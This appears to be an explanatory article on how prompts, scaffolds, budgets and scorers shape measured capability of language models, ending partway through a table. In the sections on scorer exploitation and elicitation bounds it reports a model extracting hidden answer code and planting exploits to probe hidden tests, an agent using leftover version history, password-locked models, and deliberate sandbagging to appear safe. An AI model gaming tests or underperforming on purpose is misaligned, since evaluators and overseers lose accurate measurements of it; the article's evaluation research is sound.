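# Prompt-based elicitation and the measured capability of language models

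## What an agentic test measures

Prompt-based elicitation means getting a language model to show what it can do by changing only the wording of its instructions, the facts in them, the tools it can use, and the amount of text it may produce. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how input becomes output. (Elicitation in the wider sense also includes further training.) The same model can score very differently under different instructions and tools. The effect is strongest on agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps and sees the result of each action before taking the next.

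An agentic test has more parts than an exam question. Someone writes a task statement, which gives the model its instructions and rules. A program called the scaffold, or the harness in many sources, passes messages to and from the model, runs the model's commands and manages its memory. A scorer judges the result. The setup is everything except the model and the tasks: the prompt, scaffold, tools, budget and scoring rule. Following one small task from start to finish shows how much of the setup someone had to choose.

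### One run, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair a short program, stats.py, whose one function should return the median of a list of numbers. The function works for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values rather than their average, so 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3 instead of 2.5. The evaluator puts the file on an isolated machine and hides a set of tests from the model.

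The model first receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any particular task. The blog post *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) reproduces a typical one from mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small scaffold for coding work. The prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer, and it requires every reply to contain exactly one block of code with one command. If a reply breaks the format, the scaffold adds an error message to the conversation and continues. An evaluator could instead write a scaffold that ends the run at the first malformed reply, in which case a model able to repair the median function would fail because of a formatting error.

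The evaluator next writes the task statement, which here says that the median function in stats.py returns wrong values for some lists and asks the model to find and correct the fault. If the statement also mentioned lists of even length, the model would only have to make a one-line edit instead of diagnosing the fault. A statement can also leave out something the scorer depends on. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the statement asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, the model can fail even if its script is correct.

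Now the model produces its first action, a line of reasoning followed by a command that prints the contents of stats.py. It writes both in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The evaluator has already chosen the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The evaluator has also chosen the reasoning effort, a setting on many recent models that controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it commits to an answer or an action. With less reasoning, the model might edit the function at once and miss the case that matters. Such settings can also fail to take effect without anyone noticing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found that one way of accessing the open model gpt-oss 120B did not pass on the reasoning effort correctly, so all three levels performed the same.

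The scaffold runs the command and returns the text of the file. The evaluator chose which commands are available, how long each may take and how much memory the machine has. In mini-SWE-agent, every command runs independently, so changing directory in one doesn't affect the next, as it would in a scaffold with a persistent session. These details are unlikely to matter for a ten-line file, but they do on larger jobs. In internal experiments, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least machine resources. A test that scores only a written answer isn't affected by such settings, because it doesn't run the answer on a machine.

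For its second action, the model receives the system prompt, the task statement, its own first command and the file's contents in a single input. mini-SWE-agent appends each step to the messages for the next call. This growing record is the context, and the most tokens a model can take in at once is its context window. The model rereads the whole record on every call, so the total number of tokens it processes grows quickly. If the opening messages take 500 tokens and every step adds another 500, the twentieth call takes in 10,000 tokens, and the twenty calls together take in 105,000. When a long run nears the limit of the window, the scaffold has to stop, drop old material or replace it with a summary (context compaction). The median task ends long before that point, but a job of several hours may not, and the model can then no longer see what the scaffold removed.

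The model sees the fault, edits the file, tries the function on 1, 2, 3, 4, gets 2.5 and declares that it is done. mini-SWE-agent ends the run when a command's output starts with a set phrase, or when the run reaches a cost or step limit set by the evaluator. With a limit of two steps, the model would have read the file and perhaps edited it, but it could not have checked the edit. The phrase doesn't show that the repair works, since a model can also submit a broken program.

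The scorer runs the hidden tests on the file as the model left it. The evaluator chooses what those tests count as a success. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, counts a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. If the hidden tests for the median function also required a particular error message for an empty list, which the task statement never mentioned, a correct repair would fail. Real scorers have made comparable mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". The score was 95% after repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, so the increase cannot be attributed to either change alone.

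### Pass rates and their error

One run yields a pass or a fail. Over many tasks the evaluator reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that the scorer accepts. If 60 tasks out of 100 pass, the rate is 60%, and the question is how far that figure might have moved by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imagined stock of similar tasks. For independent tasks that each pass or fail, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole stock, is then

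$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 50% to 70%. The name refers to the procedure: over many repetitions of the whole measurement, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Precision is expensive, since halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

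If the evaluator then changes the system prompt and the score rises to 66%, chance could easily explain the 6-point gain. Treated as independent measurements, the two scores have a combined standard error of 6.8 points (the square root of the sum of their squared errors). But both runs used the same tasks, so Miller recommends taking the difference task by task. If the agent solved ten tasks only with the new prompt and four only with the old one, the standard error of the difference drops to 3.7 points, because the 86 tasks with the same outcome in both runs no longer contribute noise. The interval still runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the result favors the new prompt but doesn't establish that it is better.

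Published comparisons often report differences small enough to be due to chance. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points, or a net four tasks. With one attempt per task, the strongest evidence of a real difference would be that one scaffold solved four tasks the other failed, and the other solved none that the first failed. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split that lopsided in either direction would still occur one time in eight.

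Repeated attempts at the same tasks average out the variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen for the test. In Miller's example, where tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain success, a second attempt at each task cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Uncertainty is greater when tasks come in related groups, since ten faults from one program carry less information than ten from ten programs. On one reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

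An evaluator can also count attempts differently. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts, at least as many as k, counting the c that pass, and averaging over tasks the quantity

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With ten attempts at the median task and three successes, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, about 53%. The choice of k can change the score greatly. Codex, the model in that paper, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred. Achieving the larger figure requires a way to tell which of the hundred attempts is right, which the unit tests provided in that experiment. Where users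 need the same result every time, Anthropic suggests pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of 42% and, by the same arithmetic, a pass@3 of 98%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes that the attempts are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. Agentic tests can accidentally violate independence. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the version history that earlier attempts had left on the machine.

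None of these error bars accounts for the choice of setup. A confidence interval around a score of 60% shows how the score might vary on other tasks of the same sort, under the same system prompt, scaffold, limits and scorer. If a different scaffold would have produced 75%, the interval doesn't reflect that, and adding tasks only narrows the interval around the first scaffold's score.

### A score belongs to a model in a setup

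Anthropic writes that a test of an agent is a test of "the harness and the model working together". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly says that if a larger budget would still improve the result, evaluators should describe the score as performance under that harness and budget. Yet people attribute scores to the model alone. Vats and Golev observe that public leaderboards rank coding agents mainly by model, as if the scaffold were constant. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, notes that scores from outside sources generally do not come from the same scaffold for different models on the same benchmark. The tasks can also differ under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure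 trouble.

The practice does less harm on simple question-and-answer tests. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found that developers' own scores matched independent runs, even though four common implementations use different prompts and default temperatures. Agentic tests are more vulnerable because the setup affects every step and mistakes can compound. If a task has twenty steps and failing any one of them fails the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of its runs, while a model at 95% per step completes 36%. Real agents can often recover from an error, so the drop is usually smaller, but a confusing tool message that lowers per-step reliability by a few percentage points can still lower the completion rate by much more.

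Researchers first saw on plain questions how much the setup could raise a model's score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) raised GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2% by placing solved examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) raised a later model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step". Neither change altered the model's weights. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) later found that adding the same sentence brought only marginal gains in models that already reason before they answer.

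Four distinct factors can affect a score, and all of them can apply to the median task. The form of the prompt is how its content is worded, ordered and laid out, such as whether the rules appear as a paragraph or a list. The information given is the content itself, such as whether the model is told that even-length lists are the problem or that hidden tests exist. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, what it sees of their output and what stays in its context. The inference budget is the tokens, time, money or attempts the model may use. Evaluators can also put very different amounts of work into improving all four before the final run, and may do more for one model than for another.

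A scaffold usually comes with its own system prompt, tool descriptions and default limits, so an evaluator who swaps one scaffold for another has probably also changed the wording, the information and the budget. To find out which change affected the score, the evaluator has to rerun the tasks, changing only one of these four things at a time.

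## Capability, performance and what a failure shows

Suppose an evaluator changes only the system prompt and the score rises from 40% to 60%. The model's weights are the same in both runs, so it is natural to say that the model could already do the extra tasks and that the first prompt did not elicit this ability. This description separates capability, what a model is able to do, from performance, what it does on one occasion in one setup. Cognitive scientists call this the distinction between competence and performance, following Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply it to language models through the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but nobody would conclude that he has lost the skill. For a language model, the prompt and the rest of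 the setup correspond to the lighting.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Many philosophers analyse ability with a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out one version, in which someone has the ability to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried. This is hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what would count as trying. Harding and Sharadin therefore start with a simpler account, which they think most machine learning practitioners use: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. These conditions cover everything outside the weights, including the prompt, the way the software picks each token, and the scaffold.

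The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any answer that any model has ever given, but there is almost nothing it is able to do.

Reliable success isn't enough for capability, though. Suppose the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies 57. An evaluator could write such a prompt for every pair of numbers, and the model would get every sum right without adding anything. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries to do X. The model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. This thin sense of "trying" implies nothing about intentions.

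Harding and Sharadin also propose a test for this. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that follows an instruction to output 57 fails, since it still gives 57 after the numbers change. They acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, nearly any change to the input changes the correct output, so an evaluator can make few changes that should leave the answer the same. It is also hard to say how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer.

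This account sets a low bar in one respect, because a single set of favourable conditions is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes global abilities, which a person can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which are limited to a narrow range. A model that solves a class of problems under one carefully written prompt but fails under all the ordinary ones has a local ability. It is still true that the model can solve those problems, even though most of its users will never see it do so.

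### How much help the conditions may include

"Let's think step by step" is plainly harmless help, because it contains nothing about any particular problem and so can't supply an answer. A prompt finalized before its writer saw the test tasks can't contain their solutions either, but it might contain a method that the model wouldn't have found alone. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt mainly get the model to attempt the intended task rather than another, and that step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it does.

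Help with part of a task is harder to judge. If the task statement for the median function includes the diagnosis, a successful repair is evidence only of editing ability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures the effect of such help on models that work with images as well as text. It compares three success rates on the same task: one with no prerequisite results supplied (natural capability), one with correct results supplied (intrinsic capability), and one with false results supplied (resilience capability). For the median function, an evaluator could run the task with no diagnosis, with the right one, and with a false claim that the fault affects lists of odd length. A model that succeeds 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with the right diagnosis is good at editing but poor at finding the fault.

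The same problem arises with scaffolds. If the scaffold automatically tries the function on lists of every length and reports which ones fail, it has done most of the diagnosis. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and count the scaffold among the conditions, but they regard this as a convention. When a scaffold chains many model calls in complicated ways, they prefer to treat the model and scaffold together as a new model. The ability then belongs to the combination, and crediting it to the weights would be misleading.

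### The argument that a score is a lower bound

Evaluators often say that a measured score is a lower bound on capability. The reasoning is short. Let $s(B)$ be the rate at which a model genuinely succeeds at some class of tasks in setup $B$, and define its capability as the best rate over all suitable setups:

$$C=\max_{B\ \text{suitable}} s(B).$$

Because $C$ is the maximum of $s$ over all suitable setups, $s(B_0)\le C$ for any suitable setup $B_0$ the evaluator used.

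A published score supports this inequality only if the test tasks resemble the class of tasks that the claim is about, there are enough of them for the measured rate to lie close to $s(B_0)$, the scorer accepts only genuine successes, and the setup doesn't do the task for the model. Mistakes that raise the score can make the inequality false, but mistakes that lower it are harmless here. For example, the CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score, but this error didn't stop the score from being a lower bound.

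Reporting the best score from several setups can overstate a model's capability. Suppose an evaluator tries ten system prompts, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60% with every prompt. By chance alone, the highest of the ten measured scores will be about 67% or 68% on average. Reporting that score as a lower bound would overstate the capability by 7 or 8 points, so the evaluator has to measure the chosen prompt again on new tasks.

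A low score supports much less, because a low $s(B_0)$ is compatible with any higher value of $C$. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that failure on a single item may come from ambiguous wording, an unstable generation or a fault in the program that reads the answer, so it is "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Failure becomes evidence of inability only as evaluators try other suitable setups and the model keeps failing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures have to guard at least against the capabilities a test has demonstrated and should go further, but that the test does not show how much further.

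### One success in a thousand runs

Whether a model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts is able to do it depends on what "able" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Abilities* describes a similar case. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the simple sense that they did, but not in the sense of having control over the result. The entry treats control as a matter of degree. A success rate is also a matter of degree, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of success. Below the lower one, which is vanishingly small, a task counts as impossible for the model. Above the higher one, the model counts as reliably able to do it. One success in a thousand falls in the unstable region between them.

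The lower-bound argument works well in this case if the bound is a rate. One success in a thousand independent runs gives a 95% interval for the true rate from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180. This supports the claim that the model succeeds at least occasionally, but nothing stronger. Even that may be impressive for some tasks. Random tokens would almost never form a working 200-token program, so even a rare success suggests that the model has much of what the task needs. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, the same rate would be far below the 25% expected from random guessing.

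If a model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time. As with pass@k, identifying a success requires a reliable check, so the ability belongs to the model and the check together. Harding and Sharadin add that the threshold should depend on the stakes, since even one occurrence of some harmful outputs is a concern.

The number of tasks a model appears able to solve can change several-fold depending on how often it must succeed for a task to count. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran MiMo-V2.5-Base eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 297 of them at least once and 82 every time. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, solved 121 at least once but none every time, so counting only the tasks each model solved at least once would hide that the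 weaker one wasn't reliable on any of them.

### Successes that exploit the scorer

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden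 tests.

METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It based its broader judgement, that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

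The three treatments measure different things. The figure of more than 270 hours reflects how well the model can get a passing score by any means, so it isn't a lower bound on its ability to do the work. It also reflects real skill at extracting hidden code, which the test wasn't designed to measure.

Discarding the attempts is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend. Their protocol discards every output that isn't directed at the task and computes reliability from the rest. They warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as more outputs are discarded. METR ran into this problem when it had no data left for several informative long tasks. If the model cheats more on the tasks that are hardest for it, the remaining runs also aren't a fair sample.

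Only the 11.3-hour figure can be read as a lower bound, because it counts only successes that METR accepted as legitimate. Even so, it assumes that METR caught nearly all the cheating, and the interval around it extends down to 5 hours. The figure may also be far too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a different task statement might have produced a different figure from the same weights.

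### When the interface hides the ability

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text but hasn't had the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Agent scaffolds are designed for post-trained models. They rely on system prompts, a chat format and strict rules for calling tools, so a base model placed in one often produces malformed commands or loses track of the task. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might conclude that base models can't act as agents.

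Qin and colleagues changed the base model's interface but not its weights. They presented each run as a document for the model to continue, with its reasoning in Markdown and tags around each command and its output. The document began with three steps from another model's run on the same task. If the base model submitted its work without editing anything, or repeated the same action, it got one hint. If it did so again, the run ended.

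The format alone made a large difference. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 4.3% when the whole record had to be in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% with the mixture of text and tags. MiMo-V2.5-Base improved from 14.7% to 42%. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who tried only JSON would have reported a valid lower bound of about 4% for a model that solved more than seven times as many tasks in the other format.

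The opening steps are more questionable, because they may show the model how the files are organised or open a relevant one. Qin and colleagues checked that the three steps didn't reveal the solution, and they used no more than three because some longer openings contained parts of the correct repair. Without the steps, the two models solved 24% and 28%, which are better bounds on what they can do unaided. The scores of 33% and 42% are bounds on what they can do after another model has begun the investigation.

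Some failures have causes other than the interface, however. Qin and colleagues also followed a model of their own through pretraining. Between the first and second stages, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but at the end of the second stage the model still solved only 10% of the tasks. Since almost all its calls were valid by then, most of its remaining failures must have had another cause. It reached 27% after a third stage, which added text resembling agent runs and longer contexts.

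### What prompting cannot reach

Researchers were able to find a format that helped the base models, but some abilities may appear only with a prompt that nobody would find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models like this by training them to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a particular password. Krasheninnikov (2024), one of the researchers, explains in a talk titled *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that the password could be anything and that the model behaves normally when the prompt includes it.

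The password contains no information about the task, so it can't do the task for the model. By the definition above, a prompt with the password is a suitable setup, so the model has the capability. An evaluator who doesn't know the password will still measure a low score, and searching for the password is hopeless if it is long enough. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 200 billion possibilities.

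Further training worked much better. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using additional examples, often recovered the hidden skill from a few high-quality demonstrations, even when these came from a restricted domain. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked too if someone could judge the model's answers, though somewhat less reliably.

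Fine-tuning has a drawback that prompting doesn't, because it changes the weights being tested. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a new one, and accept its success as indirect evidence about the original only if the tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. A few demonstrations are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch, but a large training set might.

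Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of their base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them in a standard agent scaffold. The two strongest had solved 34% and 22% of the tasks with the adapted interface alone, and fine-tuning raised these scores by only about 3 percentage points each. The two weakest rose from about 7% to 20% and 19%. One of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved 32% of the tasks within three attempts after fine-tuning, compared with 24% within eight attempts before it. These scores don't show whether fine-tuning taught the models new abilities or brought out ones that the adapted interface had missed.

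Commercial models have something resembling a password lock, because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks and leaves its success rate when it does nearly unchanged. They point out that unusual prompts get around the refusals and that a little further training removes them. They concede that if the training were so thorough that no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried.

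### When elicitation bounds what a model could do

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound on its capability, which a measured score doesn't provide. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what a developer would have to show to claim one. One part of this is comparing the developer's test team with the people who will use the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors has more people and more skill than the likely group of lone attackers, so if the team can't get a dangerous result, the attackers probably can't either. But no team can represent everyone who might improve a model after its weights become public. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

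The rest of the problem is that the model itself might do better in real use than in the test. With prompting, the developer starts from a model trained to follow instructions without refusing, then has to list the reasons it might still underperform. It might be averse to harmful tasks, or it might imitate what a person would write instead of working out the best approach. Training for helpfulness should remove any such habit that also appears during that training, as an aversion to harm probably would. It might not remove sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance to look safe, if the model sandbags only on a few important tests. The developer then needs a separate argument that sandbagging is unlikely.

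Redwood Research suggests checking for signs such as a score below the trend set by earlier models, or a model that fails easy problems while solving hard ones. It also judged the models of its time not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, so prompting would be enough. That judgement is less secure now that METR has observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. This isn't evidence of sandbagging, and the cheating that METR found would raise scores rather than lower them. But a developer can no longer assume the model can't tell when someone is testing it.

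Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself can remove sandbagging, provided that the model also sandbags on the training tasks, that the training penalises it for doing so, and that the penalty changes its behaviour. Redwood Research describes how each condition can fail. Suppose a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and keeps the other five for testing. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, training never penalises the sandbagging. Using training tasks closer to the test tasks would help, but the model may then learn the skill from the training. Training on human demonstrations can also hold a model back if it does better with methods that people don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as people did. With reinforcement learning, a model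 could avoid its best strategies so that the training never rewards them, although human overseers could suggest strategies and check that the model follows them.

Redwood Research still expects that a few examples would often be enough to remove sandbagging, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. The password experiments are consistent with this, but researchers built those models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently to training. The experiments also need a known level of performance to recover, so researchers can lock behind a password only a skill that the model has already displayed. Success with locked models therefore doesn't show that the same methods would uncover a skill nobody has yet seen.

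## Wording and format: the same information put differently

An evaluator can describe the faulty median function in a paragraph or in a list with the same facts. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score when the form of the prompt changes but the information in it does not. Form includes punctuation, spacing, capitalization, the order of the answer options, the required answer format, and the choice between phrasings with the same meaning. It also includes role sentences such as "You are an expert programmer", which give no information about the task.

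Changes to a prompt's wording or format have sometimes been enough to reverse which of two language models scored higher. A person who can repair a broken function would hardly notice most such changes.

### The first large measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting alone. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by varying the separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering style. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, they kept the solved examples the same, drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but several tasks had spreads of more than 70. In one task, where the model had to sort short passages into four types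 of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without the colons.

A spread is hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested, because the gap between the best and worst scores can grow but not shrink as an evaluator tries more. With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, whose largest spread was 56 points.

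A format that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, changing the format gave the other a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since that format may favour one of them. Good formats are also hard to find by gradual improvement. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as they would expect by chance.

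Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for paraphrase. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left about 175 to 240 usable versions per task. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples with each version. Including 14 more tasks and a small test of OpenAI models, the study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million answers. In tasks that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instructions lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. On another task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

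On 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases that put the models in mostly opposite orders. This overstates the effect of wording, because the most extreme pair is partly due to chance. The 175 paraphrases give over 15,000 pairs to choose from, and a score from 100 examples has a standard error of up to 5 points. A test across all the paraphrases provides better evidence, and it showed significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks. Rankings were also unstable on 14 further tasks, which used paraphrases that people had written after the models were trained.

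### How form can change a score

A language model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it, so even an extra space can change those probabilities. Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt used at least 98% of the time from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before its first output token. Tasks on which the formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads in performance, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.56 in the two settings they tried.

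One proposed reason some formats work better is that the model saw more of them in training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models trained to follow instructions consistently do worse with valid phrasings that their training didn't include. The OpenAI models that Mizrahi and colleagues tested fit this pattern. In 72.5% of cases, they did better with a benchmark's original instruction than with the average paraphrase, and for the oldest model, davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points. But this could also be because benchmark designers chose clear instructions.

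The first tokens of an answer can also affect the rest, because the model builds on what it has already written. If a prompt's layout leads the model to begin with an answer, it commits to that answer before writing out any reasoning. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 42% of 100 school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. Asking for reasoning adds an instruction rather than changing the format, but a layout that discouraged reasoning could lower accuracy similarly. Models that always reason before they answer should be less affected.

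Finally, the scorer may be at fault. If it accepts only "Answer: B", it marks "The answer is (B)" wrong even when B is correct. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the expected text, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, 11% of changes had an effect that large. Strict matching thus made large changes about twice as common, but it didn't cause all of them. The colon example comes from the second method, so it can't be explained by answers the scorer failed to recognize.

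### Does the effect survive better scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring explains much more of the effect than earlier researchers believed. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks and compared the usual scoring rules with a judge, a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it matches the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with this method and half a point with the judge.

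However, switching to the judge also changed how the model answered. The judge scores a written answer, whereas comparing probabilities doesn't let the model write one, so some of the stability may come from letting the model answer in its own way. The mathematics benchmark MATH supports the argument more cleanly, because its usual scorer, a program that recognises equivalent expressions, already gave results as stable as the judge's. A scorer therefore doesn't have to be a language model to avoid the problem.

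Rankings also became more stable, though not equally on every benchmark. Hua and colleagues measured how similarly two templates rank the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. It reached 0.90 there when they added three commercial models, probably because rewording a prompt rarely puts a weak model above a much stronger one.

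People also checked a sample of the answers by hand. Gemma-2's result was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. An average can stay steady while the answers beneath it change. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets question $i$ right. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

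$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)+\operatorname{Mean}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The first term measures how much difficulty varies between questions, and the second measures how much results on the same question vary between prompts. Suppose a model answers four questions under two prompts. It gets two questions right both times, a third only with prompt 1 and the fourth only with prompt 2. Its score is 75% with either prompt, so the spread is zero. But the first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so two thirds of the variance comes from the prompt. An evaluator who needs only the average score can ignore this, but it affects whether a user gets the right answer to a particular question.

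Romanou and colleagues found that the second term made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

They also measured how much accuracy fell on six multiple-choice benchmarks under different kinds of prompt change. They allowed any change that kept the correct answer the same and left everything needed to find it in the prompt. This is looser than the definition above, so typing errors and added personas count. The table gives the loss in percentage points under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

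| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
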